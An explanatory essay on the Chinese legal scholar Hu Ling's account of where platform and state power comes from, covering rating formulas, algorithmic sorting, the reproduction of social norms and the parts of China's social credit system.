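# Hu Ling on the sources of power in digital society: scoring, algorithms and norms

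## Who is Hu Ling, and what question does the article ask?

"The sources of power in digital society" is an article by Hu Ling (胡凌), a Chinese legal scholar who studies the internet, about how online services come to govern the people who use them. Hu asks where power comes from in a society where companies, and not only the state, can direct what people do. His answer, given in the subtitle, is scoring, algorithms and the reproduction of norms. Whoever runs the ratings and automatic rankings repeatedly rewards some conduct and penalises other conduct. This keeps informal rules of good behaviour in force and gives the operator power over everyone who depends on a good score.

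The article, whose full Chinese title is 数字社会权力的来源:评分、算法与规范的再生产, appeared around 2019 in 交大法学, the law review of Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The title makes part of the thesis clear, but the evidence for the reasoning behind it comes mostly from Hu's other writing from those years, above all Hu (2018), *论赛博空间的架构及其法律意蕴* ("On the Architecture of Cyberspace and Its Legal Implications").

### A legal theorist of the internet

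Hu trained in jurisprudence, the theory of law, and has taught both it and internet law. According to the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics staff page *Hu Ling* (2021), he earned his bachelor's and master's degrees at Peking University between 2000 and 2006, finished a doctorate at the University of Hong Kong in 2011, and began teaching in Shanghai in April 2012. He has since returned to Peking University as an associate professor. His profile there, *Ling Hu*, lists an interest in the internet as "a means of production" and a 2016 book on the political and economic origins of internet law.

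Political economy here means the fairly orthodox Marxist view that the way a society organises production shapes its law, and that when production changes, the law has to follow. The 2018 paper opens with this view, describing law as part of a superstructure that changes with the underlying economy.

Two earlier papers lead to the article's question. "The Political Economy of Governing ISPs in China" came out in *The China Quarterly* in September 2011. Internet service providers (ISPs) stand between the state and the user, so a government that wants to control what people do online has to work largely through them. "From Software Governance to Governance through Software" followed in 2014, and its title describes a shift from regulating software to regulating with it. Together, the two titles nearly contain the later question, since they present private companies as intermediaries and software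 as a means of governing.

In 2016 Hu also called the way Chinese internet companies grew 非法兴起, an "illicit rise". As Hu restated it in 2018, new firms beat older industries in the contest for productive resources, turn existing social relations into productive ones, and then press for legal recognition of the result. In copyright, for example, platforms brought works online first and left the owners to opt out afterwards, under "safe harbour" rules that limited the platforms' liability. Owners could in principle withdraw from a platform that had used their work without permission, though Hu remarks that some ended up embracing the internet instead.

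### Law, norms, markets and software

The older idea that Hu builds on comes from the American law professor Lawrence Lessig. In a book of 1999, which he revised as *Code version 2.0* (2006), Lessig argued that four things regulate what people do: law, social norms, markets, and architecture, meaning the way a space is built. Online, the architecture is software. Hence the slogan "code is law", which rests on a pun that Hu spells out for Chinese readers: the East Coast of the United States produces legal codes, by democratic procedure, and the West Coast produces computer code. (Hu credits another American scholar, Joel Reidenberg, with getting to the point first, in 1998.)

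Suppose a driver doesn't want to accept a short fare across town. The law can fine the driver for refusing, norms work through other people's disapproval, and the market works through what the ride pays. Didi, the Chinese ride-hailing company, has also used the fourth regulator. Hu notes that its designers hid passengers' trip information from drivers so that drivers could not turn people down because of it, and routed calls between the two sides through virtual numbers to prevent harassment. A driver who can't see that a fare is short can't refuse it for that reason, so nobody has to catch the driver, disapprove or pay more.

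Of the four, norms had been rather neglected in China. At about the time of Hu's article, the legal scholar Dai Xin (2019) argued in *重新发现社会规范* ("Rediscovering Social Norms") that lawmakers and scholars were so occupied with extending formal rules to the internet that they gave too little attention to the informal ones, which also affect how people behave there. Hu's subtitle also lists norms, alongside two much newer instruments, scoring and algorithms.

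### Scores, sorting and norms

A social norm here means an informal rule of conduct that people uphold through approval and disapproval, without a court. One example is the expectation that a taxi driver takes the next passenger instead of choosing among passengers, whether or not regulations require it.

Scoring (评分) means turning records of a person's or firm's conduct into a number, grade or rank that others act on. The result can also be a colour, as with the health codes that Chinese cities introduced in 2020, after Hu's article. These put a green, yellow or red mark on each resident's phone, and guards at stations and shopping centres let people through or turned them away according to the colour. The University of Cologne's *Rule by Algorithm* (2026) emphasises that a change of colour could take away a person's freedom of movement with no decision by a court or police officer to appeal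 against, and that the person could not see which inputs or logic had produced it. The example is extreme, because most scores make people lose money or customers but don't restrict their liberty.

A reputation score is a narrower kind of score, meant to help strangers judge how far they can trust someone. On Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, buyers' reviews add up to a row of hearts, diamonds or crowns beside the seller's name. Traders have always had reputations, but now, according to *“秘密自治”的数字平台信用评分* ("The 'Secret Autonomy' of Digital Platform Credit Scoring"), a company creates and runs the whole mechanism of trust, while users extend it by taking part. The "secret autonomy" in the title refers to the company's control over how it produces and uses a score and what remedy it offers. A seller with a poor score may not know the standard, and nobody outside the company can check the result.

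In algorithmic sorting, a computer program automatically ranks, matches or excludes people, goods or content. For example, when someone in Beijing orders lunch on the delivery app Meituan, a program chooses the courier. Programs often use scores to sort people, because ranking requires something to rank by, but an app can also match people by distance alone, without scores.

The remaining phrase in the title, "the reproduction of norms", is the least familiar. A norm survives only as long as people keep rewarding and penalising one another according to it, and it may change in the process. A platform that asks for a rating after every ride has taken over part of this rewarding and penalising.

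Hu had already connected several of these pieces in 2018, when he divided his theory of code into three versions. In the first, which is Lessig's, code controls behaviour. In the second, code also produces economic value, so designing a service is part of production as well as a way to restrain users. The third combines political control and commercial production in one small mechanism, which Hu calls "account–data–scoring" (账户—数据—评分). An account ties activity to an identifiable user, data record the activity, and a score puts a value on it. A company can use this mechanism to increase transactions and a government can use it to keep order, which is presumably why Hu writes about power in "digital society" and not just the power of platforms.

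### China between 2014 and 2019

By the time of the article, ride-hailing, food delivery and mobile shopping had made rating strangers and being rated a routine part of city life. In June 2014 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan for a national social credit system, a set of state programmes that record and publish how trustworthy people, firms and public bodies are, and reward or penalise them accordingly. Sesame Credit, a commercial trust score from the Alibaba group's finance arm, followed in 2015. Foreign coverage tended to present these developments as peculiarly Chinese, but *The Global Age of Algorithm*, an essay in the *Made in China Journal*, treated social credit as part of a worldwide turn to algorithms.

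China's E-commerce Law, which took effect on 1 January 2019, strongly emphasizes how platforms make and apply their own rules, as the Peking University law professor Xue Jun explains in *The online business platform as rule maker and rule enforcer*. Legal scholars were then only starting to write about algorithmic power (算法权力), the ability to direct what people do through automated decisions and the data behind them. Ma (2018), in *智能互联网时代的法律变革* ("Legal Change in the Era of the Intelligent Internet"), already saw a structural shift in the relation between power and rights and called for new ways of regulating through code.

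### Why a lawyer would ask where power comes from

Lawyers trace a state's power to a constitution and the statutes made under it. A platform is a company whose online service connects users, sellers or workers and sets the rules for their dealings. It has no constitution or statutes to give it power. Formally, it has only a contract with each user, and the user can leave.

Hu thinks the contract explains very little. Hardly anyone reads a user agreement, and skipping it makes almost no difference to using the service, so he likens it to a notice posted by the owner at the entrance. Demands for fuller disclosure only make the agreement longer. Users must still accept all the terms or go without the service, and they still cannot tell what they have accepted. Employment law fits platform work poorly too. Ride-hailing drivers and live-streamers are not legally employees of the platforms they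 work through, yet in Hu's account the platforms manage and monitor them far more closely than a traditional firm would.

To find where that control ends, Hu examines seven disputes. One is whether Baidu, the search company, may use cookies to track people for its advertising network when they do not really know about it. Another is whether shops with internet cameras must tell customers about the live broadcast. A third is whether users of the microblogging site Weibo can have a rival service copy all their posts at once. Hu reads all of these seemingly small points of contract or consumer protection as disputes over how far users can alter the architecture they are in, and he places the possible answers on a four-point scale. At one end, users must accept every basic function and default setting, and the company owes them no technical information beyond operating instructions. At the other,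 they may change even the basic settings without asking. Hu finds that where a company has written its rules into the defaults, the law tends to favour the company in order to protect its investment, existing contracts or business model.

Even a formal right may change little. Chinese rules already required services to let users close their accounts, but Hu reports that this made progress only after regulators reviewed the main companies' terms in 2017. The review did not settle whether the companies would permanently delete the data they had already collected.

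The seven disputes concern what users may switch off, copy or delete. None is about a score, which is a little odd because the paper puts scoring at the core of its theory. A driver with complete control over the app's settings would still need good ratings to get work, and a theory of defaults does not cover that pressure. This leaves an obvious gap for an article on scoring and norms to fill.

Other Chinese scholars explain digital power differently. *数字社会背景下超级平台私权力的法律规制* ("Legal Regulation of Private Power of Super Platforms in Digital Society") traces the power of the largest platforms to the rights that users give up in their agreements, the state's tacit consent or authorisation, and a technical advantage that lets platforms empower themselves. *数字权力的理论谱系* ("A Theoretical Genealogy of Digital Power") argues that power is a capacity to act and organise, which human communities had long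 before modern states monopolised its legitimate use, and that digital power only seems to have escaped the state. Zhou and Huang (2026), in *数字权力的“第三领域”属性* ("The 'Third Realm' Character of Digital Power"), doubt that dividing power into public and private helps much, and propose a third category.

Hu's answer works at a lower level than these, that of everyday behaviour. Scoring might explain why a driver who has never read a platform's rules cleans the car before the first fare of the morning and stays polite to a rude passenger. An agreement or an official authorisation may explain why the platform can set rules, but not why the driver behaves this way.

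## How do scores and algorithms become a source of power?

A ride-hailing company ties each ride to an account, records it and asks the passenger for a rating. A program uses the rating to decide which drivers get the next requests, or which ones stay on the service. Drivers notice and start doing whatever seems to earn five stars. They clean their cars and act politely more regularly than they did when only one passenger's good opinion was at stake. The company steers drivers without giving them orders, by choosing what to ask passengers and how much each answer counts.

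Hu is more firmly committed to some of these links than to others. Accounts, data and scores come from the "account–data–scoring" mechanism of 2018, and the article's title adds algorithms and norms. The order of the links is a reconstruction. So is the claim that drivers strengthen or change a norm by adjusting to it, though it is hard to see what else "the reproduction of norms" could mean. "Reproduction" (再生产) is also a Marxist term for how an economy keeps renewing the conditions it needs for production. Given Hu's Marxism, the allusion is probably deliberate. Good conduct by drivers and sellers would then be one of the conditions a platform has to keep renewing.

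The 2018 paper helps a little with the last link, from conduct to power. In it, Hu aims to show how power grows inside an architecture and extends outward, so he doesn't look for someone who gave the company its authority.

Passengers rate Uber drivers, but the company decides what effect the ratings have. In *The Rating Game*, a study of Uber that draws on in-depth interviews, Chan (2019) treats passengers' monitoring of drivers as a tool of algorithmic management. Ratings can directly determine whether someone is able to keep working, and workers feel pressure to score well even though they may not know how the company measures them.

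### One seller, two formulas

A made-up example shows how much that decision can matter. A seller has 200 ratings that average 4.8 out of 5. Then, perhaps because of a bad batch, the next 20 average 3.0. The platform hides any seller below 4.5. If it averages all 220 ratings, the seller has (200 × 4.8 + 20 × 3.0) / 220, or about 4.64, and buyers see the shop. If it averages only the last 20, the seller has 3.0 and is hidden, even though neither the seller nor the buyers have done anything differently.

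The platform could also average a number of ratings in between. If the older ratings are evenly spread, the average of the last N ratings, for any N from 20 to 220, is 4.8 − 36/N. That reaches 4.5 at N = 120.

| Ratings that count | Average | Do buyers see the seller? |
|---|---|---|
| Last 20 | 3.00 | No |
| Last 60 | 4.20 | No |
| Last 120 | 4.50 | Yes, just |
| All 220 | 4.64 | Yes |

The formula also changes how sellers are rewarded for behaving. When only the last 20 ratings count, four ratings of 3.0 are enough to hide a seller who had been at 4.8. On the all-time average, the same seller could collect 40 of them and stay visible. But the all-time average makes it harder to recover from a bad start. A seller whose first 200 ratings average 3.0, and who then earns a steady 4.8, needs 1,000 of the better ratings to reach 4.5 on the all-time average but only 17 on the short one. An all-time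 average therefore rewards sellers for being very careful at the start and lets them relax once they are established. With a short window, a bad week can hide even an established seller, but sellers can recover quickly even after a bad year.

Real platforms differ in this respect. Yang, Zhang and Hao (2025) report in *基于评分规则的电商平台评论系统仿真研究* ("A Simulation Study of E-commerce Review Systems Based on Rating Rules") that shop ratings on Alibaba's Tmall and product ratings on its rival JD.com cover the last 180 days. Shop ratings on Pinduoduo, a discount shopping app, cover only the last 90 days, while the retailer Suning averages all ratings. Amazon also counts all ratings but has given recent ones more weight since 2015. Ratings also affect where a product appears in search results, and platforms use them as an entry requirement for promotions, which is similar to the cut-off in the example.

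### What the formula does on its own

Yang and colleagues also simulated what happens to a market when only the rating formula changes. Their platform has two sellers whose goods have the same fixed quality and price. Thirty new buyers arrive in each period. Buyers' tastes are modeled as positions on a line with one seller at each end, and buyers are happier with the product nearer to them. They don't know their own position at first, but the more reviews there are to read, the better they can judge it. Disagreement among past ratings makes their guesses about a product's value less reliable. They look at the top-ranked product first, buy it if they expect to gain from it, and otherwise turn to the other one.

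After buying, buyers find out how well the product suits them. Some return it, and some leave a good, middling or bad rating, worth 1, 0.5 or 0. The probability of leaving a rating rises with the square of the gap between what a buyer expected and got, so most ratings come from people who were surprised. The platform then ranks the products for the next period. The displayed rating, the return rate, sales, the share of viewers who buy, and a constant that stands for everything else each make up 20% of the ranking score.

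The researchers compared an all-time average with moving windows of one, two, three and four periods. They did this for three kinds of product, ranging from "search" goods, where buyers can rely largely on the displayed rating, to "experience" goods, where personal fit matters more. They ran each of the 15 combinations 20,000 times, with 50 periods per run. To keep the starting order from affecting the results, they left the products unranked for the first five periods.

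The gap in total sales between the two identical sellers grew over time under every formula and was widest under the all-time average. The ranking seldom changed under that average, so whoever got ahead early tended to stay on the first page and keep selling. Moving windows erased old leads and let the sellers swap places more often. But shortening the window didn't always help. With a one-period window, very few ratings counted, and for goods where fit mattered more, much of the moving window's advantage could disappear.

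With the all-time average, fewer buyers usually chose the top-ranked product when the other would have suited them better, except with experience goods, where the formulas did about equally well. The all-time average also usually brought in more reviews, but that isn't entirely good, because people in the model write reviews when their expectations were wrong. For search goods, the one-period window produced the most reviews, which the researchers attribute to it misleading buyers the most.

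This is pretty good evidence for the part of Hu's argument about power. The two sellers offer the same thing, so one gets ahead by chance, and the formula affects how long the lead lasts. The main results also held when the researchers doubled the rating's weight in the ranking to 40%. They suspect that the all-time average also partly explains an earlier finding by other researchers, that a product's first reviews have a decisive effect on its later reputation.

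The simulation isn't evidence about norms, however, because its sellers cannot improve, cheat or respond in any other way. If anything, it suggests that a platform can have considerable power over sellers without norms being involved, so Hu's subtitle seems a bit narrow. Letting sellers respond might also change who benefits. Yang and colleagues cite a 2023 model by Carnehl, Stenzel and Schmidt in which sellers set their own prices, and giving recent ratings more weight helped sellers but could raise prices for buyers and slow their learning. With fixed prices, a moving window usually brought buyers' expectations closer to what they got.

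### Three objections

People cared about their reputations long before online ratings. A village shopkeeper who sold bad flour lost customers, and nobody considered this a new source of power. Wu Dezhi (2023), in *网络社会道德的普泛化及其法律规制* ("The Generalisation of Morality in Online Society and Its Legal Regulation"), argues that algorithms and data analysis turn strangers back into acquaintances. Wu thinks morality, which had lost its central place in keeping order in a society of strangers, has become important again online.

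This kind of discipline is old, but one company can now adjust it for everyone at once. In the village nobody set a formula. Each neighbour weighed the flour against whatever else they knew about the shopkeeper, and some forgot sooner than others. On Pinduoduo a shop's bad ratings stop counting after 90 days because the company chose that period, and it could presumably choose 30 or 300 days instead. Wu worries that online moral judgement has spread so far that it threatens freedom and dignity, and wants the law to provide a right to be forgotten so that people can start afresh. The length of the rating window already largely determines when a seller can do so.

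Another objection is that talk of power overlooks what ratings are for. Pazos, in *The Case for a (European?) Law of Reputational Feedback Systems*, calls them essential in the digital economy because they build trust between traders and consumers and help consumers choose. Wilson and De Paoli (2019), in *On the ethical and political agency of online reputation systems*, are less favourable, saying that the main approach to trust online has been to reduce or even remove the need for it. On either view, people can buy from distant strangers and expect the goods to arrive.

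The objection is true, but it does Hu's argument little harm. Sellers can't do without a score because it is useful. If it were useless, buyers would ignore it and its owner would have no power over anybody. The objection does count against treating the power as simply bad. Liu Quan, in *网络平台的公共性及其实现* ("The Public Character of Online Platforms and How to Realise It"), holds that platforms' private power over sellers reduces the harm that sellers do to others and makes up for what government regulators cannot manage, but also that platforms easily abuse it. A platform also still has to choose a formula. In the simulation, the all-time average usually matched buyers to products better but always divided sales less evenly, so somebody has to decide whose interest comes first, and at present the platform does.

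Buyers can often just leave a platform, but a seller who moves to another site starts there with no ratings unless the new site accepts the old ones. The better the seller's record, the more they lose by leaving. Newcomers, over whom the platform has the least power anyway, lose the least.

Manipulation is a harder problem for Hu. Yang and colleagues mention sellers who insist on a good rating before they will accept a return, but their model leaves out fake reviews and fake orders. "The 'Secret Autonomy' of Digital Platform Credit Scoring" warns that unsupervised scoring invites manipulation. Cheating seems to be a sign of the platform's power, since people don't bother to fake a score that doesn't matter, but this supports only half of Hu's thesis. A seller who extracts five stars from an unhappy customer has submitted to the score while ignoring the norm of honest dealing that it was supposed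 to uphold. If enough sellers do this, buyers will stop looking at the stars and the platform will lose its power over sellers too.

### Whose norms?

Even if most people don't cheat, it isn't obvious which norms their scores sustain. Some of these norms are clearly older than the platform. Passengers disliked rude drivers before there were apps, and buyers have always disliked sellers who lie about the goods. When a customer gives one star for a lie, the platform collects disapproval that already existed and gives it more effect.

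Other things that affect a seller's position have no such history. Nobody disapproves of a shop because few of the people who look in the window buy something, yet Yang and colleagues include the share of viewers who buy in their ranking score, and report that real platforms take it into account. They also include returns. A buyer who sends back a coat because it doesn't fit may have no complaint against the seller, but the seller still drops in the ranking. The platform's rule therefore gives sellers a reason to discourage returns that both sides would otherwise think fair.

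The process can also change an old norm. If sellers disappear when their average falls below 4.5, a rating of four out of five pulls a seller towards that cut-off, even if the buyer meant that everything was fine. Buyers who understand this may start giving five stars for ordinary service, and sellers may come to expect it. People would still be rewarding good service, but a four-star rating, once an ordinary way to say "good", would now be a penalty.

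Scores probably both record norms and reproduce them. Hu's word "reproduction" suits the customer's stars much better than the return rate. Finding out how much the stars themselves add would require comparing how people behave before and after a platform introduces or drops a rating. If drivers were just as polite without one, the score would only have been recording a norm they followed anyway.

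### What the law might do

Hu (2018) identifies "opt-out" and "informed consent" as the central legal devices that protected the growth of online architecture. He especially emphasises users' ability to choose when he discusses how to govern that architecture. He was writing about architecture in general, so applying this to scores extends his view. He doesn't seem to have built a separate law of scoring on it later either. *Dynamics in Chinese Digital Commons* (Hu 2025) has chapters on infrastructure, property, labour and governance, but none with scoring in its title.

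For buyers, choice might work as it does on eBay, which shows the numbers of good, neutral and bad ratings separately for the last month, six months and year, so a buyer who cares about recent service can look at the month. Choice works less well for sellers, who are the ones being scored. If they could choose their own formula, each would pick the one that gave them the highest score, and the scores would soon be useless to buyers, so sellers need some other protection.

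Most of the other proposals treat the formula as a rule that its maker must justify. China's E-commerce Law already requires platforms to be open, fair and impartial when they write their service agreements and trading rules. Liu would go further, holding platforms to basic standards of procedural and substantive justice and having courts review platforms' abuses of power.

The "Secret Autonomy" paper favors joint governance by everyone who takes part in the scoring. Pazos raises the possibility of comprehensive EU rules for reviews and ratings.

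Under rules like these, the seller with 20 bad ratings could know how many ratings count, hear in advance if that number will change, and have someone outside the company check the calculation. The rules wouldn't stop the shop from disappearing after a fourth bad rating if the platform openly chose to count only the last 20. A published formula is also easier to game, since a seller who knows that only the last 20 ratings count can work out how few friendly ones it would take to recover.

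## Does the argument fit China's social credit system?

Hu's "account–data–scoring" mechanism covers governments as well as companies, and a government can punish someone with a bad record more severely than by hiding their shop. China's social credit system therefore seems an obvious test of the argument. The system has several parts that work quite differently. Hu's argument fits company scores well, city scores fairly well, and the blacklists, which carry some of the heaviest penalties, rather badly.

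Hu writes mostly about companies. Nishant Dilip Sharma, reviewing Hu's 2024 book *Digital Architecture and Law*, writes that it focuses on the technology giants that own the infrastructure. Some of Hu's work on platforms still bears on social credit, and Yang Fan (2023) draws on two of his papers in *个人信用治理的法理反思及其制度安排* ("Jurisprudential Reflections on Personal Credit Governance"). Yang Fan cites a 2020 paper to argue that platforms earn a small but steady surplus from the data on every transaction, and so have no built-in reason to share that data. If Hu is right, a government that wants to build scores from company data will meet some resistance. Yang Fan cites the other paper, from 2021, to argue that companies often present a scoring algorithm as a service that runs by itself, mainly to look transparent.

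### There is no single score

Klöber (2023), in *Rules for Ensuring the Accuracy of Social Credit Data*, describes China's public social credit system as a set of linked initiatives under the heading of "trust", not a comprehensive way to monitor and rank everyone. Kuo (2024), in *Social Credit System in China*, likewise finds various systems at different levels and in different sectors. The government does not give every citizen one score, although many people outside China believe it does.

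The State Council's 2014 plan, *社会信用体系建设规划纲要（2014—2020 年）*, called for credit records covering the members of society, but a credit record doesn't have to include a score. Mac Síthigh and Siems (2019), in *The Chinese Social Credit System*, wrote that the system, once complete, could score each citizen's sincerity, honesty and integrity, and that the score could help determine whether someone could rent a flat or buy a plane ticket. That forecast hasn't come true. *Trust is good, control is better*, a Leiden dissertation, finds that the Communist Party's vision for the technology has often clashed with what officials could put into practice.

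| Part | Who runs it | What goes in | Role of algorithms | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial credit records | The central bank and licensed credit agencies | Loans and repayments | A statistical model estimates the risk of default | A dearer loan, or none |
| Blacklists | Courts and government agencies | Unpaid court judgments, serious breaches of duty | Little beyond matching names | Travel bans, lost permits and contracts |
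| Local scores | City and county governments | Mostly government files | Anything from adding points to prediction | Perks, or closer official attention |
| Commercial credit scores | Companies such as Alibaba's finance arm | What people buy, pay and do online | Machine learning | Waived deposits, easier borrowing |

### Loans and Sesame Credit

Traditional credit agencies work under fairly narrow rules. As Yang Fan explains, they should collect only the key facts, check them, not lend money, and stop using negative records after a set time. Their models predict only whether a person's loan account will go well or badly over a given period. These predictions give lenders power over borrowers, but the norm involved is that people should repay what they owe, and a neutral agency has little to gain by changing it.

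Sesame Credit is much less restricted. Zuo (2020), in *Governance by Algorithm*, describes programs that learn from consumers' behaviour and predict how creditworthy someone will be in future transactions and social dealings. Yang Fan points out that as such programs learn, facts that once had no bearing on credit can start to count. The programs also rely mainly on what people do online, so an active internet user may score higher than an inactive one in the same circumstances.

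This is close to what Hu describes. If a heavy user outranks an equally honest light user, the score rewards using online services more, which was never a norm of honest dealing. Other companies also use the score, whereas an Uber driver's rating matters on Uber. Online lenders pay to connect to Sesame Credit and use it to control risk when customers register, log in, verify their identity, or move money in or out.

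People who object to a score rarely get to court. Yang Fan found more than 300,000 results for "Sesame Credit appeal" on Baidu's question-and-answer site, but by September 2021 only six published judgments centred on whether credit-scoring rules were lawful and reasonable, and nearly all favoured the platform. Search results are a poor count of grievances, because many will be repeats or general advice. But if even one in a thousand reflected a real dispute, there would still be 300.

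The central bank, the People's Bank of China, has tried to take back control. Its 2021 rules treat platforms' credit scoring as credit reporting, which needs approval. At the end of 2020 it fined a company called Pengyuan for handling personal credit without permission, which was its largest fine for a credit agency up to then. By 2023 there were just three commercial agencies for personal credit, one still being set up, and state-owned firms or industry associations had helped to found all three. Yang Fan suggests that platform scores could compete strongly with the central bank's own system. The bank's efforts to control scoring suggest that the scores do give someone power.

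### City scores

In 2016 the Hangzhou city government and Sesame Credit built a city score together to foster trust and automate some market regulation. Zuo reports that many other cities then built similar systems with their own indicators. Von Blomberg (2019), in *The Social Credit System and China’s Rule of Law*, describes experiments with scores for businesses, citizens and the administration itself. In Rongcheng, a city in Shandong province, residents started with 1,000 points and gained or lost points for listed acts, a system simple enough for a clerk to run on paper.

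According to Yang Fan, local governments borrowed the idea of scoring individuals directly from the central bank but used different data. Most of it came from files that government departments had gathered through their work, which could include administrative penalties and criminal records.

The source of the data matters a lot for Hu's argument. A platform's ratings come from passengers and buyers, but a city score based on department files mostly reflects breaches of the law. A driver who runs a red light loses points because a police officer or a camera recorded it, regardless of what the neighbours think. Wang Wei (2021), in *公共信用的正当性基础与合法性补强* ("The Legitimacy of Public Credit and How to Strengthen Its Legality"), reports a view that "public credit" simply measures whether people carry out their legal duties, rather than whether they keep their bargains. On that view, the state's scores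 reproduce law more than social norms.

Some cities also gave points for good deeds such as volunteering, which is much more a matter of norms. But Dai argues that when the state turns an informal norm into a legal requirement, following it can come to mean something else, and people may lose their own reasons for doing so. Points could have the same effect. If sweeping a shared staircase earns points, a neighbour who does it may seem to want the points rather than to be kind.

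The more residents need a good score, the more power a city gets from scoring them. Most people can ignore a score that only brings a small discount, but a Taobao seller can't ignore star ratings. Wang Xiuzhe is more worried in *大数据背景下社会信用体系建构中的政府角色重新定位* ("Repositioning the Government's Role in Building the Social Credit System", 2021), because the government gathers the information, evaluates people and imposes the penalties. Wang argues that this combination expands official power and reduces people's rights over their own information. A platform also does all three, so on this point Wang's argument supports Hu.

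It is much less clear whether city scores changed how residents behave. Zuo's paper is a theoretical synthesis and leaves the case studies for later. Zuo cites a 2018 study by Kostka, which found that Chinese public opinion mostly supported social credit, but people can approve of a score without changing their behavior.

### Blacklists

China's best-known blacklist names people who could obey a court judgment but refuse to, which usually means they owe money. They can't buy plane tickets, among other things, and other agencies add their own restrictions. Shen Kui, in *社会信用体系建设的法治之道* ("The Rule-of-Law Path for Building the Social Credit System"), identifies the policy behind this as 一处失信，处处受限 ("break trust in one place and face restrictions everywhere"). Shen argues that the system's stated purpose is honesty, but that it also serves to strengthen enforcement of the law.

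This has very little in common with a driver's star rating. A judge decides a case, the debtor doesn't pay, and a computer only has to match an identity number against a list. A driver rated 4.7 always has some reason to be a little more polite, while a debtor on the blacklist mainly has to pay. Someone who has never lost a lawsuit may hardly think about the list. The list's power comes from the court and from the agencies that act on it, so a lawyer can trace that power in the usual way.

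Chen, Lin and Liu, in *Rule of Trust*, identify four mechanisms in the social credit system: information gathering, information sharing, labelling and joint sanctions. Labelling can involve a score, but an official can also label someone a "trust-breaker" without calculating one.

Blacklists do involve norms, because they can shame people. Von Blomberg says the social credit system gives naming and shaming new prominence. Many local courts have shown defaulters' faces, home addresses and telephone numbers on the messaging app WeChat, and Yang Fan notes that neighbours can recognise the person even if the court blurs the identity number. Dai observes that laws requiring people to disclose unfavourable information may be intended to provoke this sort of disapproval. A blacklist can therefore help uphold the norm of paying one's debts, even without a formula. This fits a little awkwardly with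 Hu's subtitle, which groups norms with scoring and algorithms.

### When a list becomes a score

Through the judicial system, platforms can obtain details that the public can't look up, such as whether someone has complied in an enforcement case and when the case closed. According to Yang Fan, they use algorithms to turn these details into credit scores, which they then use in their own services. Even platforms outside the joint-penalty scheme can collect information about defaulters and do the same. A debtor who finally pays may be removed from the court's list but presumably still have a lower score on some platform, calculated with a formula that no judge has seen.

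This partly supports Hu's argument. The blacklist itself involves little algorithmic sorting, but companies that do a great deal of it use the blacklist's data. Companies also build the state's own tools. Baidu built and upgraded the official Credit China website, and Tencent developed its mobile app. *Governing Digital China*, a book based on fieldwork and national surveys, describes such firms as consultants and insiders to the state.

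Hu (2023) allows for this kind of arrangement in *作为规则的推荐算法* ("Recommendation Algorithm as Rule"), where he argues that how far an algorithm becomes a rule depends partly on how regulators contract work out to platforms. He is discussing recommendation algorithms, but the idea also applies quite easily to court data, where a company turns a judge's yes-or-no finding into a number.

### Norms, laws, numbers and code

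Zuo's account relates these parts historically. Governance moved from social norms to laws, then to numbers, meaning statistics, and finally to code. Each step relied more on computation and made it possible to govern more people over a larger territory, which Zuo calls the "scaling effect". But the older ways of governing remain underneath and limit the newer ones, which Zuo calls the "layering effect". A program that learns needs statistics, and statistics need categories that come from laws and social norms.

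Zuo rejects the idea that code could eventually replace law, because code depends on law and social norms. A program that predicts which borrowers will default has to learn from counts of past defaults. Nobody could count defaults unless the law defined a debt and people broadly accepted that borrowers ought to repay.

Hu and Zuo can agree that scores depend on norms, but Hu's "reproduction" emphasises how scoring affects those norms. In Zuo's account, norms mostly support and constrain the code, and the danger is "freezing", where heavy reliance on numbers and code locks a bad rule in place. The two accounts are compatible, since a norm that a program rewards in the same way every day may become harder to change. But Hu's claim needs a limit, because the scoring program can't be the whole source of the power if it depends on law and existing norms.

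Zuo also calls blacklists "a return to socio-legal institutions". Dai had compared the branches of social credit in one framework, as competing tools of reputation. Zuo objects that this hides the difference between software that predicts behaviour and the state's traditional power to punish. A theory that calls everything "scoring" is open to the same objection. Zuo finds, from an initial review of the evidence, that the branches using machine learning have worked well on a large scale only when coordinated with legal and social institutions.

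### A wider family of ratings

Mac Síthigh and Siems treat the Chinese system as one of many rating systems. They compare these systems by who drafts them, who uses them, their aims, their scoring method, where they apply, whether they use algorithms, how they are enforced, and who is accountable. Their examples include systems outside China. American firms developed consumer credit reporting from the nineteenth century and applied statistical methods to it from the 1960s. eBay added mutual ratings soon after it opened, to deal with allegations of cheating, and can exclude users whose ratings are very low. Facebook has confirmed that it rates its users' trustworthiness internally.

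This supports Hu's decision to write about digital society in general, although American lenders judged borrowers' character long before they had computers. The similarities between these systems can also hide the difference that matters most to someone with a bad record, which is that a debtor can't opt out of the courts the way a seller can leave eBay.

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for regulating AI, which Kuo discusses, would have prohibited using AI for "social credit". Such a ban would not cover most of what a court blacklist does, since matching names against a list hardly requires AI.

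### Where the rules stand

Chinese lawyers have long objected to joint penalties. *Debating the Legality of Social Credit Measures in China* (von Blomberg and Ahl, 2024) reviews their arguments that the penalties lack a proper legal basis, are disproportionate, punish people twice, or have no real connection to the original breach. It also discusses signs that recent legislation is responding to these objections. In December 2020 the central government told agencies to base their penalties on law or central policy, and in November 2022 the state planning agency published a draft social credit law for comment. The draft had not become law by March 2025, when the Party and the State Council issued *关于健全社会信用体系的意见* ("Opinions on Improving the Social Credit System").

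These opinions set out a system with unified rules that covers every type of organisation and person, and they call for rewards and penalties to be lawful and reasonable. They treat the government as a subject of the system as well as the scorer. Public bodies that break their promises in procurement or investment deals are supposed to have this recorded and face limits on applying for public funds. An official credit evaluation is to serve as the starting point for judging companies' credit.

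The opinions also call for integrating public and market credit information. This could turn the loose exchanges between courts and platforms into national policy. It would also require companies to share data that, if Hu was right in 2020, they have good commercial reasons to keep to themselves.

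## How was the article received, and how did Hu develop its ideas?

Chinese scholars cite Hu fairly often, but there is little evidence of how they received this article. In a sample of five papers on algorithmic power, internet governance, personal credit and digital law, all five cite Hu, but only two cite "The sources of power in digital society", each in a footnote and without discussing or disputing it. The sample is far too small to show that nobody has challenged him.

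Chen Canqi (2023), in *平台滥用算法权力的法律规制* ("The Legal Regulation of Platforms' Abuse of Algorithmic Power"), makes more use of the article. Chen cites it for the claim that algorithmic power rearranges the relations between other social powers and connects online and offline life. But Chen gives a different answer to Hu's question of where the power comes from. Chen names better technology, data from a large base of interacting users, and capital, but not norms. Chen mentions that Uber manages its drivers through a rating algorithm, but treats this as an advantage that comes from holding data.

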